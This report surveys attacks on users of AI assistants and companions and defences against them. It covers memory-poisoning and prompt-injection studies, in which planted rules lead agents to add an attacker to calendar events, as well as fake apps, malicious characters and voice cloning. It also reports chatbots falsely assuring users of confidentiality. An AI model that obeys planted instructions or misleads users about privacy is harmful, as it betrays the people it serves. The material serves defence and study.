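The warnings seemed to have almost no downside. The researchers made 840 direct requests to remember something, and the models complied with all but one, saving the right content about 95% of the time. But under the improved warning, the model is supposed to save a memory only when the user explicitly asks. The test consisted entirely of explicit requests, so it could not measure the loss of everything an assistant would otherwise remember from ordinary conversation.

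### Asking the user and showing the source

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested a reminder that the assistant must get the user's confirmation before saving a rule from an outside source. The planted rule told the assistant to add the attacker to the user's calendar events. When the rule was in an image or PDF, the reminder cut the rate at which OpenClaw and Claude Code saved it from 50–83% to 0–6.7%. With plain text, OpenClaw still saved the rule 66.7% of the time and Claude Code 84.4%.

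The difference probably comes from how the text arrives. An assistant opens a PDF with a separate tool, which marks the contents as coming from outside. Plain text enters the conversation directly, and the attackers had phrased their rule as if the user had written it. The reminder also relied on the model to recognize when to ask. If the software displayed a confirmation box before every save, the check would not depend on the model's judgment, but many users would presumably start clicking "yes" without reading.

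Once the assistants had saved the false rule, it still worked 96.7% of the time on both, even though the reminder also told them to confirm before sharing information because of a stored rule. After five harmless conversations, the calendar attack still worked about 87% of the time on OpenClaw and 93% on Claude Code, though the success rate of a similar attack on OpenClaw's email fell from 37% to 10%.

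A user can also ask the assistant to report every action it takes. When Zhang and colleagues added this request to the inbox check, the hidden email's full success rate dropped to between 1.8% and 23.2%, depending on the agent and model. But the assistants still saved the false memory in 34–95% of cases. The report therefore helps only if the user reads it and knows how to find and delete the memory.

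Showing the source of each memory would make this easier if the recorded source is right. Louck shows how an attacker can disguise it. An assistant that summarizes a stranger's page may save the summary as its own note. A trusted tool may repeat something the attacker wrote, or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another. In Louck's tests, a defence that tracked how each memory derived from earlier ones stopped all the direct attacks but let through 47% of the disguised ones.

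### Binding a memory's authority to its origin

In Louck's solution, software outside the model labels each memory as trusted or untrusted when the assistant first saves it, based only on where the memory came from. A memory from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action such as a payment, but one from a web page or a stranger's email cannot. Anything the assistant derives from untrusted material is also labeled untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. The assistant can act on an untrusted memory only if two independent trusted sources confirm the crucial detail or the user approves that exact action.

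Across eight language models, this rule reduced attack success to 0%. On unprotected assistants, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of disguised ones succeeded. The rule also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The attacker's wording has no effect on the decision because a fixed rule makes it. The result depends on the software labeling each source correctly. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, 67% of the attacks succeeded.

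The main drawback is that the user must approve every action that rests on an unconfirmed outside source, even if the source is honest. Requiring more than two confirming sources would make the system safer but interrupt the user more often. When Louck removed the option of confirmation by trusted sources, the share of tasks the assistants completed fell from 96% to 77%.

The rule also covers only the assistant's own actions. Louck acknowledges that an untrusted memory can still bias an answer, and that answers remained heavily biased under every defence tested, including this one. In the invented savings case, the user moves the money, so the defence with the best results would not have prevented the loss.

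### What is different about companions

None of these six studies tested a companion product. Azdoufal's demonstration on the Eiliko robot comes closest, but it relied on flaws in the company's systems, not on something the robot had read. The risk to companion users is therefore inferred from assistants that handle email, calendars and code.

Outsiders generally have fewer ways to plant false memories in a companion than in a work assistant. A work assistant may process dozens of strangers' emails a day, while many companions read only what their user types or uploads. But users may paste in a message from an ex-partner or an article about loneliness and ask what the companion thinks. Pasted text resembles the plain-text case in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where the reminder to ask for confirmation worked worst. An outsider may also have more direct methods, such as logging in as the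 user and editing the memories, or publishing a character whose persona they wrote.

Companions depend on memory more than work assistants do. A work assistant with an empty memory can still draft an email, but a companion that has forgotten the user's divorce, nickname and shared jokes is no longer the same companion to that user. Memories also shape how a companion behaves. An attacker could plant a false memory that the user likes firm advice about money, or that the two have agreed to keep certain subjects private. Zhang and colleagues note that assistants like OpenClaw store descriptions of their own identity alongside facts about the user. The same kind of attack might therefore change a companion's character, although nobody in these studies tried this.

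This dependence gives several defences greater drawbacks. A companion that saved only what its user explicitly asked it to remember would seem inattentive, and one that asked for confirmation every time the user confided in it would make conversation feel like filling in a form. The checklist from Torres and colleagues rejects any memory that scores badly on whether it could change the assistant's behaviour. That rule is sensible for an office assistant, but a companion's most valued memories are often the ones that change how it behaves, such as a request to be gentler in the mornings.

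Origin labels work better for companions, because most of what a companion needs to remember comes from the user. A deployer could let the companion save memories from the user's own words but not from uploaded documents or links. The user would lose little, though they would have to mention anything in an article that they wanted the companion to remember. Pasted text could still plant false memories unless the app gave users a separate place to put it.

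People attached to a general assistant may be the most exposed. Most of the companion users in Elon's survey had used ChatGPT, which combines personal conversations, persistent memory and outside content. Someone might ask it to summarize an investment page in the morning and talk to it about their divorce in the evening. A false memory planted during the first conversation would still be stored when the second turned to money.

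## Lookalike apps, copied characters and other impersonation

An outsider who can't break into an account or plant a false memory can still impersonate the assistant or its company, for example by publishing an app with a similar name, copying a popular character or sending an email in the company's name. Such an impostor usually starts without the user's history and relies on a name, logo or web address the user already trusts. Criminals used several of these methods against users of general assistants in 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence that they have targeted people attached to a companion.

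### Fake apps and browser extensions

App stores contain many imitations of ChatGPT. Malwarebytes' *Attack of the clones* (2025) summarizes research by the security company Appknox, which found everything from spyware to harmless "wrappers", unofficial apps that pass the user's messages to a real model. A wrapper's replies can be good, so the user can learn little from their quality about who else is reading the conversation. A fake companion app could work the same way, but WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's blog, mentions such apps only as something attackers might try.

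Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, are better documented. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that imitated a legitimate extension, made by a company called AITOPIA, that adds an AI chat sidebar to any website. The imitations asked permission to collect anonymous usage data, but every 30 minutes they sent the attackers the user's full conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the addresses of all open tabs. The two had more than 900,000 downloads, and Microsoft detected activity from them at over 20,000 organizations.

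The victims of these extensions were still talking to the real ChatGPT or DeepSeek, so they could not have detected the theft from the replies. The thieves also obtained the users' past conversations, which an impostor usually lacks.

Similar extensions kept appearing in 2026. eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* describes about 30 that posed as tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* traces one that was first called "Google Gemini" and later "AI Agent". In March, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) described a "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" that offered to remove the ads OpenAI was introducing and instead copied users' conversations. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported on an AI-branded extension that sent its operators every character the user typed in the address bar.

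### Imitation chat windows and messages from the company

An extension can also imitate the assistant. In October 2025, the security company SquareX demonstrated one that draws an exact copy of a browser's AI sidebar (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, the copy gets its answers from a real model and alters them only when the user asks for certain kinds of instructions, adding a harmful step. SecurityBrief US notes that the extension needs only permissions that many ordinary extensions request, and that it can behave normally until a suitable question comes up. A fake companion built this way could chat normally for weeks and mislead the user only when they mentioned savings. SquareX demonstrated the attack but reported no victims.

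The companion app flaw that Oversecured found would also let a malicious app on the same phone display a phishing screen, such as a fake login page, inside the companion app's interface.

Scammers already commonly pose as the makers of AI assistants. ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Enters Top 10 Most Impersonated Brands in Phishing Scams* (2026) reports figures from the security company Check Point for the second quarter of 2026, when ChatGPT accounted for 1.1% of phishing attempts that imitated a brand, compared with 23% for Microsoft. In the most notable scam, attackers told people that their payment for ChatGPT Plus had failed, then stole their card details. In early 2026, scammers also set up a fake OpenAI advertising platform to target marketers, PPC Land reports.

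These messages imitated the company. A message that claimed to come from the companion itself might say that the companion was about to be deleted, or offer to restore it after the service had closed, but so far people have only argued that this could happen. Even a routine notice about a failed payment may work better on an attached user, because the fear of losing access to the companion would give them a reason to act quickly and check less.

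### Harmful instructions on the genuine site

ChatGPT and Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page on the service's own site. Kaspersky (2025) reported in December that attackers had used this feature to spread malware. They got ChatGPT to write what looked like a guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser on a Mac, and removed everything else from the conversation. Then they bought Google ads for searches such as "chatgpt atlas". Readers who followed the guide ran a command that installed an infostealer and a backdoor, which lets an attacker return later.

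The security company Huntress traced a real infection to the same trick. The victim had searched for how to clear disk space on a Mac and clicked a sponsored link to a ChatGPT conversation, according to Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware*. IT Brew (2025) explains that because the victim types the command, the browser downloads nothing itself and its protections often don't apply.

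The usual advice to check the web address would not have helped here, because the address was correct. OpenAI hosted the page, but a stranger had arranged what it said. The victims presumably trusted ChatGPT's competence and felt no particular attachment to it. Still, the logins stolen through the false guide to disk space could include one for a companion app, which could let the thief take over that account.

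### Characters written by strangers

On a platform where users publish characters, an outsider can write a persona and use the platform's own model and audience instead of imitating the app. Character.AI has more than 10 million user-made characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) explains that a user needs only a name and a greeting to add one, and that characters are public by default. It also describes a keyword filter meant to block slurs and profanity, but the researchers found a chatbot whose description called it a pedophile, and reported it.

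Copying someone else's character can be just as easy. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 custom chatbots from six platforms. Of the 7,050 from Character.AI, 1,819 had public instructions that anyone could paste into a new character. OpenAI's store does not publish the instructions behind custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, but the researchers reconstructed the instructions for 22,961 of them.

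Zhan and colleagues showed that written instructions are enough to make a chatbot draw out personal information. Whether the chatbot's author receives that information depends on the platform. Custom GPTs can pass data to outside services, and Martin Navarro, Ma and Such (2026) counted 44,102 parameters for passing such data across 5,286 GPTs, or about eight each. If a platform allows no such connections and hides chats from chatbot authors, the character would have to persuade the user to enter the information somewhere else, such as in a form on another site. That extra step gives the user a chance to stop, although an attached user may be more willing to go along.

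Audits have found many chatbots that break the rules, but much less evidence of creators trying to rob users. Hou and colleagues counted 15,146 chatbots with misleading descriptions and 1,366 that collected sensitive information in violation of their privacy policies. They had details of data collection for only 5,498 GPTs, so if all 1,366 came from that group, about a quarter of those GPTs broke their own policies. They also classed 15,996 chatbots as having "malicious intent", but they based this category on harmful content such as hate speech, which does not show that the creator wanted to exploit anyone. The study also can't be used to estimate a rate for Character.AI, because the researchers found its characters by searching for words from a list of toxic terms.

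Policy violations are equally poor evidence of theft in OpenAI's store, since a GPT can break a rule against romance without deceiving its user. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, found that 58.7% of 782 custom GPTs violated OpenAI's policies. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the violations included helping students cheat and forming romantic relationships, and that some of the offending GPTs were removed from the store as a result.

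*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) looked more directly for attacks and found no malicious redirects among 1,000 GPTs. However, its sample favored GPTs that could run code or handle files, which are unlikely to be companions. The researchers also saw usage growing so fast that they suspected automated accounts were inflating it. A character's popularity may therefore be a poor measure of how many people have found it trustworthy.

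Tests of Character.AI have mostly looked for harmful replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran simulated users against a boyfriend character and a girlfriend character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) ran simulated users in crisis against therapist, friend and bully characters. Neither paper looked for characters that collect information for the people who created them.

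The nearest real cases involve customer service. Jawa (2025), in *Threat Intelligence Briefing*, describes public custom GPTs that posed as support assistants for an airline and a cryptocurrency company. Jawa works for Doppel, which sells protection against impersonation, and warns that such GPTs could ask for passwords or link to phishing sites. But Jawa says there was no confirmed case of a custom GPT directly linking to a phishing site or spreading malware.

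Researchers have shown the technique works. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024) describes a weather GPT that inserts links to a malicious site in its forecasts, and SecurityWeek reports on one that asks for login details and sends them to an outside server. A companion character could do the same, but none of these audits documents one that did.

### Earlier impostors on smart speakers

Amazon and Google faced a version of this problem when they let outside developers publish add-ons for their voice assistants. Amazon calls these add-ons skills, and users start one by saying its name, without installing anything. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) showed how a malicious skill could answer in place of the one the user wanted.

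Alexa chose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the command. A skill named "sleep sounds please" could therefore open when a user politely asked for "sleep sounds". Around 60% of the 156 users in the researchers' survey had said "please" when opening a skill. Amazon and Google approved all the confusingly named skills the researchers submitted.

Four of those skills imitated a popular Alexa skill and collected no private information. The paper's results table lists 872 users over three weeks, but its introduction gives more than 2,699 in a month. Some users had clearly opened the wrong skill. More than 20% of the requests that the imitations did not recognize were for sounds that only the original offered.

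A skill could also pretend to hand control back. It might say "Goodbye" and keep listening, or impersonate another skill when the user asked for that one. In the survey, 78% of users relied on a skill's goodbye or silence, rather than the device's light, to judge that it had stopped. Google Assistant announced each new skill with a distinctive accent and a special sound. The researchers recorded the announcement and played it from their own skill, and their participants could not tell the difference.

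The following year, the German security company SRLabs used the same weakness to ask for passwords. *Smart Spies* (2019) describes voice apps that passed review as harmless and then changed their behavior, which did not trigger a second review. The apps appeared to fail to open, stayed silent for a while and then announced a security update that required the user's password. Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019) reports that eight such apps, disguised as horoscopes or random-number generators, reached the stores before Amazon and Google blocked them. SRLabs tested again that December and found that the attacks were still possible.

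No criminals took part in either project, but Zhang and colleagues found one suspicious skill by another developer, called "me a dog fact". The name makes sense only as a way to catch people saying "tell me a dog fact", a request meant for a more popular skill.

### Recognizing an impostor

A user who suspects that an AI companion is an impostor can test it by asking about a detail that should appear only in their past conversations with the real one. A copied character or fake app without that history would fail the test.

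The test stops working once someone else has the conversations, and some conversations have already been leaked or stolen. *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (Williams, 2026) reports that Oversecured examined 17 companion apps with more than 150 million users and found a possible route to stored conversations in ten. Users can't replace years of leaked conversations the way they would replace a leaked password.

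Users may also excuse a wrong answer, as the volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' trial did when their AI partner forgot a name. If a user had typed their real login into a fake app, the app could get the right answer without any leak by forwarding the question to the genuine companion and showing the reply. This relay is hypothetical for companions, but criminals could relay the pictures that banks once used to prove the bank's identity in the same way.

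Customers of these banks each chose a picture, which the bank displayed on its login page to show that the page was genuine. The bank told customers not to enter their password if the picture was missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether people obeyed. They had 67 customers of one bank do ordinary tasks online, and at one login they replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature.

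Of the 60 people whose responses the researchers could confirm, 58 entered their password. Some participants were role-playing with invented accounts and had nothing to lose, but 23 of the 25 who used their own accounts also entered their passwords. In the next task, the researchers showed a full-page browser warning, and 14 of 22 people using their own accounts stopped. One participant ignored the warning because the page behind it displayed the right picture, which that person took as a sign of safety.

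Most participants were students working in a university classroom, and they may have wanted to finish the tasks or assumed that nothing bad would happen. Lee and Bauer therefore ran a larger online study with an imitation bank, described in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. They also discuss an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, who staged attacks on a system that computer science students used to submit their work.

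| Study | Who took part | Share who missed or ignored the missing picture |
|---|---|---|
| Schechter and colleagues | 25 bank customers using their own accounts | 92% |
| Lee and Bauer | 482 people using an imitation bank over several days | 73% |
| Herzberg and Margulies | Students who could earn bonus points by spotting attacks | About 40% |

The students' better result probably overstates how well ordinary users would do. The students knew that attacks might happen and were rewarded for finding them. Herzberg and Margulies also excluded the 26% who did not try. If all of those students had missed the attacks, the share who caught them would have fallen from about 60% to roughly 44%. Herzberg and Margulies credited their result to making users click the picture before logging in. Lee and Bauer found that this kind of change did not necessarily help, although a blinking picture discouraged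 some people from logging in when the picture was missing.

A badge beside a companion's name would have the same weakness as the bank's picture, because the user has to notice when it is missing. Someone who opens the app in distress wants comfort and is unlikely to inspect the screen or ask for a code word first. The impostor can also blame an update, which would be believable because real updates do change companions.

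It is safer to have software do the checking, as a passkey does for a website. Zhang and colleagues built a similar safeguard for smart speakers, a detector that looked for skills imitating the assistant's own phrases and for users trying to address the assistant or another skill. It caught all 25 attacks they staged, and when it flagged a real user's attempt to switch, it was correct about 96% of the time. They could not measure how many real attempts it missed.

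### Store review, verified characters and a fixed channel

App store review removes some impostors, but a store's approval can make the rest more convincing. OX Security reported the two chat-stealing extensions to Google on December 29, 2025. According to CyberInsider, both were still available a day later, and the more popular one carried a "Featured" badge, which is meant to indicate good practice. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) reports that both were gone by late January.

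Scale makes review harder. During the five months of Hou and colleagues' study, 5,462 chatbots disappeared from the six platforms, and the researchers thought only 132 had probably broken a policy. A single review also can't catch an app that changes afterwards, as SRLabs showed. A voice app runs on its developer's server, but a character platform that stores the persona itself can test the character again after every edit. The platform could chat with it as a lonely user might and check whether the character asks for money or identifying details.

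Verifying who wrote a character would help users find the original of a much-copied one, but how the platform displays that verification also matters. According to *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), people who wanted to stay anonymous in January 2024 could not list a GPT in OpenAI's store, but they could share it by link, and its page looked much like a listed GPT's. Users could easily have assumed that the store had accepted it. A platform should therefore show the author's status outside the chat, because a character could imitate a notice inside it, as the rogue skill imitated Google's announcement. Even then, a verified author can write a dishonest character, and the researchers assumed that malicious builders would register with false details.

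A deployer could also promise to make all contact through one fixed channel, such as a message center inside the app. Any email, text or call claiming to come from the companion would then be fake, even if it included personal details about the user. This rule is simpler than judging whether a message sounds right, but it protects only people who know it. SlashGear's *Alexa And Google Assistant Hacks Let Eavesdropping Smart Speakers Do Voice Phishing* points out the same problem with the rule that smart speakers never ask for passwords. Character.AI's practice of having new characters email users to draw them back works against such a promise.

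The bank in Schechter and colleagues' study had also given its customers a simple rule, and nearly all of them broke it when they saw a plausible notice. A deployer would do better to support the promise with its design. It could leave login and payment links out of its emails and repeat every genuine notice inside the app, so that anyone worried about a failed payment could check there. This should work fairly well against false emails, though nobody appears to have tested it on companion users. It wouldn't protect users from a malicious character or a shared chat, because they encounter both on the genuine service.

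## Cloned assistant voices

Many assistants speak, and a familiar voice can make a caller seem genuine before they explain anything. Scammers already use voice clones to pose as relatives and executives. An assistant's voice is easier to copy than a person's, though there is only indirect evidence that users would mistake the copy for the real assistant.

### How cloning works

A typical cloning system has a speaker encoder and a speech generator. The encoder reduces a sample of someone's speech to a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, which describe the voice but not the words. Developers often train the encoder on recordings labeled by speaker, so that two recordings of the same person produce similar numbers. The generator then uses the embedding to turn new text into speech in that voice. Some newer systems skip the separate embedding and have the generator continue directly from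 the sample.

Speaker-recognition software, which some banks use to identify callers, also relies on embeddings. It usually compares two of them, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and the software accepts the caller if the score is above some threshold. A good clone should score highly because the generator is designed to reproduce the same voice. Tang and Groh (2026) warn in *VIPBench* that a bank's system would probably accept some clones that a human listener would hear as a different person.

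Current systems need only about ten seconds of speech to clone a voice. Tang and Groh made each clone from a single recording, and the recordings in their collection averaged 11.6 seconds. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used each speaker's responses to two prompts. The study made its clones with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

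### When the original is synthetic

A good voice sample is easier to get from an assistant than from a relative. An attacker can open an account, choose the same voice as the target and have the assistant read as much text as needed, picked to make the best sample. A scammer imitating someone's daughter has to find a recording of her, perhaps on social media, and it may be short or noisy. One clone of an assistant's voice would also work on every user who had chosen that voice, whereas a scammer who imitates relatives needs a new sample for each family.

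An attacker may be able to use the assistant's voice without cloning it. Some deployers license a stock voice from a speech company's catalog, and the company may sell the same voice to other customers. Anyone who buys access can produce speech that matches the assistant's exactly, because it comes from the same generator. If the voice is exclusive to one assistant, the attacker can still try to get the assistant to say the necessary sentences, record them, and play the recording to someone else.

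*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that even a convincing match with a human voice does not prove that the person was speaking. The argument is stronger for assistants because an assistant's voice is a software setting rather than the product of one body. Thousands of unrelated conversations may use the same voice at once, so even a perfect match shows only that the caller had access to it.

A deployer could commission an exclusive voice, which would stop attackers from licensing the same voice from a catalog but not from cloning it. Voices that users upload are harder for an outsider to obtain, because the attacker would need a sample from the user's account, a leak or the person whose voice it is. Three of the 30 companion apps in Brigham and colleagues' study allowed such uploads.

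### Whether listeners notice

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans and recruited 604 listeners online. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some clips were synthetic. In the second, the other 300 heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated.

Tang and Groh repeated the first kind of test on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners and 100 American public figures. They took real recordings from interviews and podcasts and made the clones with another commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. The table shows how often listeners in each study thought they were hearing the same speaker twice. The first column of results gives the median listener's rate, and the second gives the average across pairs.

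| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of a different person | 4% | 27% |
| Two clips of the same clone | 100% | Not tested |

Clones were about equally convincing in the two studies when compared with a second real recording of the speaker. Listeners accepted the clone as the speaker 83% as often as the real recording in the first study and 86% as often in the second. The raw acceptance rates differ more, but much of that gap probably comes from the recordings. Tang and Groh's listeners also struggled to recognize the same speaker in two real recordings, perhaps because one person can sound quite different in two interviews.

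Listeners did worse when they had to say whether a voice was artificial. In Barrington and colleagues' second experiment, they correctly labeled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips helped somewhat. Accuracy varies widely across other studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many found 60% to 80%, though one measured 42% among university students. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used audio from scam calls, 22 participants averaged 6 correct answers out of 16. That sample is too small to establish that people do worse on scam calls than on other speech.

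Evidence on whether training helps people identify synthetic voices is mixed. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand improved accuracy only slightly.

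All of these experiments used copies of human voices, so applying their results to assistants requires inference. An assistant's user already expects an artificial voice, so a slightly mechanical tone would not give away a fake. The user would have to notice that it was the wrong artificial voice. The last row of the table has the closest evidence on whether people could do this. When both clips came from the same clone, at least three-quarters of Barrington and colleagues' listeners called them the same speaker every time. This resembles a case in which an attacker has licensed the assistant's own stock voice. Neither study tested clones of synthetic voices.

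Familiarity with an assistant's voice could make a clone easier or harder to detect. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not identify the first speaker, whereas someone who talks to a companion every evening knows its voice very well. Earlier research Tang and Groh cite found that listeners who know a person's voice are better at recognizing that person across different recordings. A long-standing user might therefore excuse a small difference as a bad connection, or notice it sooner than a stranger would. A telephone line would make the difference harder to notice because it removes some detail from the sound.

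### Fraud against families and firms

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. Distress scams, in which a relative's voice seems to call for help, cost victims more than $5 million. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-assisted fraud that used the email of an executive or supplier, but that figure includes AI-written messages as well as cloned voices. Together these two categories make up about 4% of the total losses. As with romance scams, the totals include only cases where victims noticed the AI.

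The largest recent case involves firms. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an indictment that accuses three people of stealing about $129 million. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, including hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. An accounting employee would get an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes their face, on a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer, whom the group also impersonated, for payment instructions.

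The defendants have not been convicted. Police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) lists their extradition as pending. If the charges are accurate, the cloned voice played a fairly small part in the scheme. It confirmed the story already given in the email, then passed the employee on to someone who, according to prosecutors, sometimes worked from a handwritten script.

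*AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (600 WREC, 2026) reports that a mother lost $5,400 to scammers who had cloned her daughter's voice. Such calls depend on panic, which a scammer using an AI companion's cloned voice could probably cause only by threatening that the companion would be deleted.

None of these cases involved a cloned assistant voice, but the FBI doesn't count such calls separately in its published totals, so a few may have gone unrecorded. The closest demonstration, in the 2018 smart-speaker research, replayed a recording of only a few words from a Google Assistant announcement through a device the user already owned. The techniques needed for a phone call in a cloned companion's voice work separately, and combining them is plausible but so far undemonstrated.

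### Audio watermarks

An audio watermark is a pattern that a speech generator adds to its output and that software can detect but listeners can't hear. Speech companies mainly use watermarks to show that a recording is synthetic, but an assistant's user already knows its voice is synthetic. A deployer could instead use a private watermark to show that speech came from its own service.

Phone lines can degrade audio watermarks. A traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Digital calls compress the sound by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and designers prefer to hide watermarks in those same details. Designers can train a watermark to survive compression, cropping and background noise, but an attacker can also change the speed, re-record the speech from a loudspeaker or pass it through software that rebuilds the voice from a compressed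 description. No design so far seems to survive all of these changes.

An attacker who clones the voice with other software has no watermark to remove. The user's phone could treat a missing watermark as a warning, but if ordinary calls sometimes destroy the watermark, the phone would also raise false alarms about genuine speech.

An attacker could also get the real assistant to read out a message and play the recording to a victim. The recording may still contain the deployer's watermark, which would make the fraud look authentic. The deployer could reduce this risk by including an account number in the watermark. Software could then check whether the speech came from the victim's own account, and investigators could trace the account that produced it.

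### Signed audio and caller authentication

A digital signature gives much firmer proof inside the app. The deployer's server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the audio, and the app checks the code with a matching public key, which fails if anyone has changed the audio. The signature should also cover the user's account and the time, so that an attacker can't reuse speech from another conversation. The app should not play audio that fails the check, since users tend not to notice when a sign of authenticity is missing.

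Signatures stop working when the sound leaves the app, because a phone call or a recording from a loudspeaker is new audio that the original code doesn't cover. A signature also wouldn't reveal a stolen account or a false memory, because the deployer would sign whatever the real assistant said. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) predicts that criminals will forge or damage such marks as they become common. The paper also cites US government research in which people distrusted authentic content more when its label was broken than when it had no label. If a deployer's checks often failed by accident, users might therefore learn to distrust their real companion or ignore the warnings.

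In the United States, a caller authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN has the caller's phone company sign each call to indicate how well it can vouch for the number. The receiving company checks the signature and may display a mark on the recipient's screen. This makes it harder to fake a deployer's number, but it doesn't verify the voice. A scammer who calls from a number they legitimately rented can pass the check, and calls through a messaging app don't use the system.

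The signature is also only as reliable as the company that provides it. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues note that Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, was fined $1 million. The Federal Communications Commission found that Lingo had given the calls the highest level of attestation, even though the caller had faked the number.

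### A rule against phoning first

A simpler defence is to extend the promise of one fixed channel to phone calls, so that the assistant never calls a user first and any unexpected call claiming to be from it is fake. Ashraf argues more generally that people are so poor at detecting fakes that defences should focus on the decision to comply. This rule does so by giving the user a reason to hang up before the caller asks for anything.

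Firms often have employees verify a caller by calling back on a known number. Ashraf expects criminals to respond by intercepting those calls and answering in a cloned voice, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. A user of an AI assistant can check more safely by hanging up and opening the app they already use. This would fail if the app were a lookalike or the attacker also controlled the account.

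The rule has to cover voicemail and voice messages too, or an attacker would switch to those. It also rules out features some people might value, such as a morning call to someone who lives alone. The deployer could keep most of the benefit by having the app send a notification and letting the user start the conversation.

A marketing professor quoted in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) recommends that families use a secret word. Someone with an AI companion would probably set up the word in conversation with it, so the word wouldn't protect them from anyone who had the chat history.

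## When a companion service is sold or shut down

A third party can also gain control of people's companions by buying the service that runs them. The purchase is lawful and gives the buyer nearly every part of the assistant at once: the model, the characters, the saved conversations, the accounts and the app. Users log in the next day and find the same companion with the same memories. In the invented savings case, a new owner could have made the companion recommend the investment platform without stealing a password or planting a false memory.

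When a companion service is sold, the new owner may have different plans for it than the one users chose to confide in, though most buyers presumably want to keep their customers. A closure creates another risk, because it leaves users looking for a replacement, which a dishonest third party could offer.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

The company behind Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell all or nearly all of its assets, free of earlier claims.

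According to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal information if the company was sold, and Character.AI had updated the policy on July 1, while already looking for a buyer.

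The chatbots had told users something different. When asked whether conversations were private, one called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission. The states' lawyers gave the court a similar example from a test by two consumer groups, in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Your privacy is my top priority" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A language model playing a therapist will tend to say what a therapist would say, whatever the company's policy allows. An attached user is probably more likely to ask the companion about privacy than to read the policy.

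In early November, the company gave bidders a template contract. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for. But the states did persuade the court to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on the sale of personal data. Nguyen (2026) announced the appointment on behalf of Oregon's attorney general on November 18 in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

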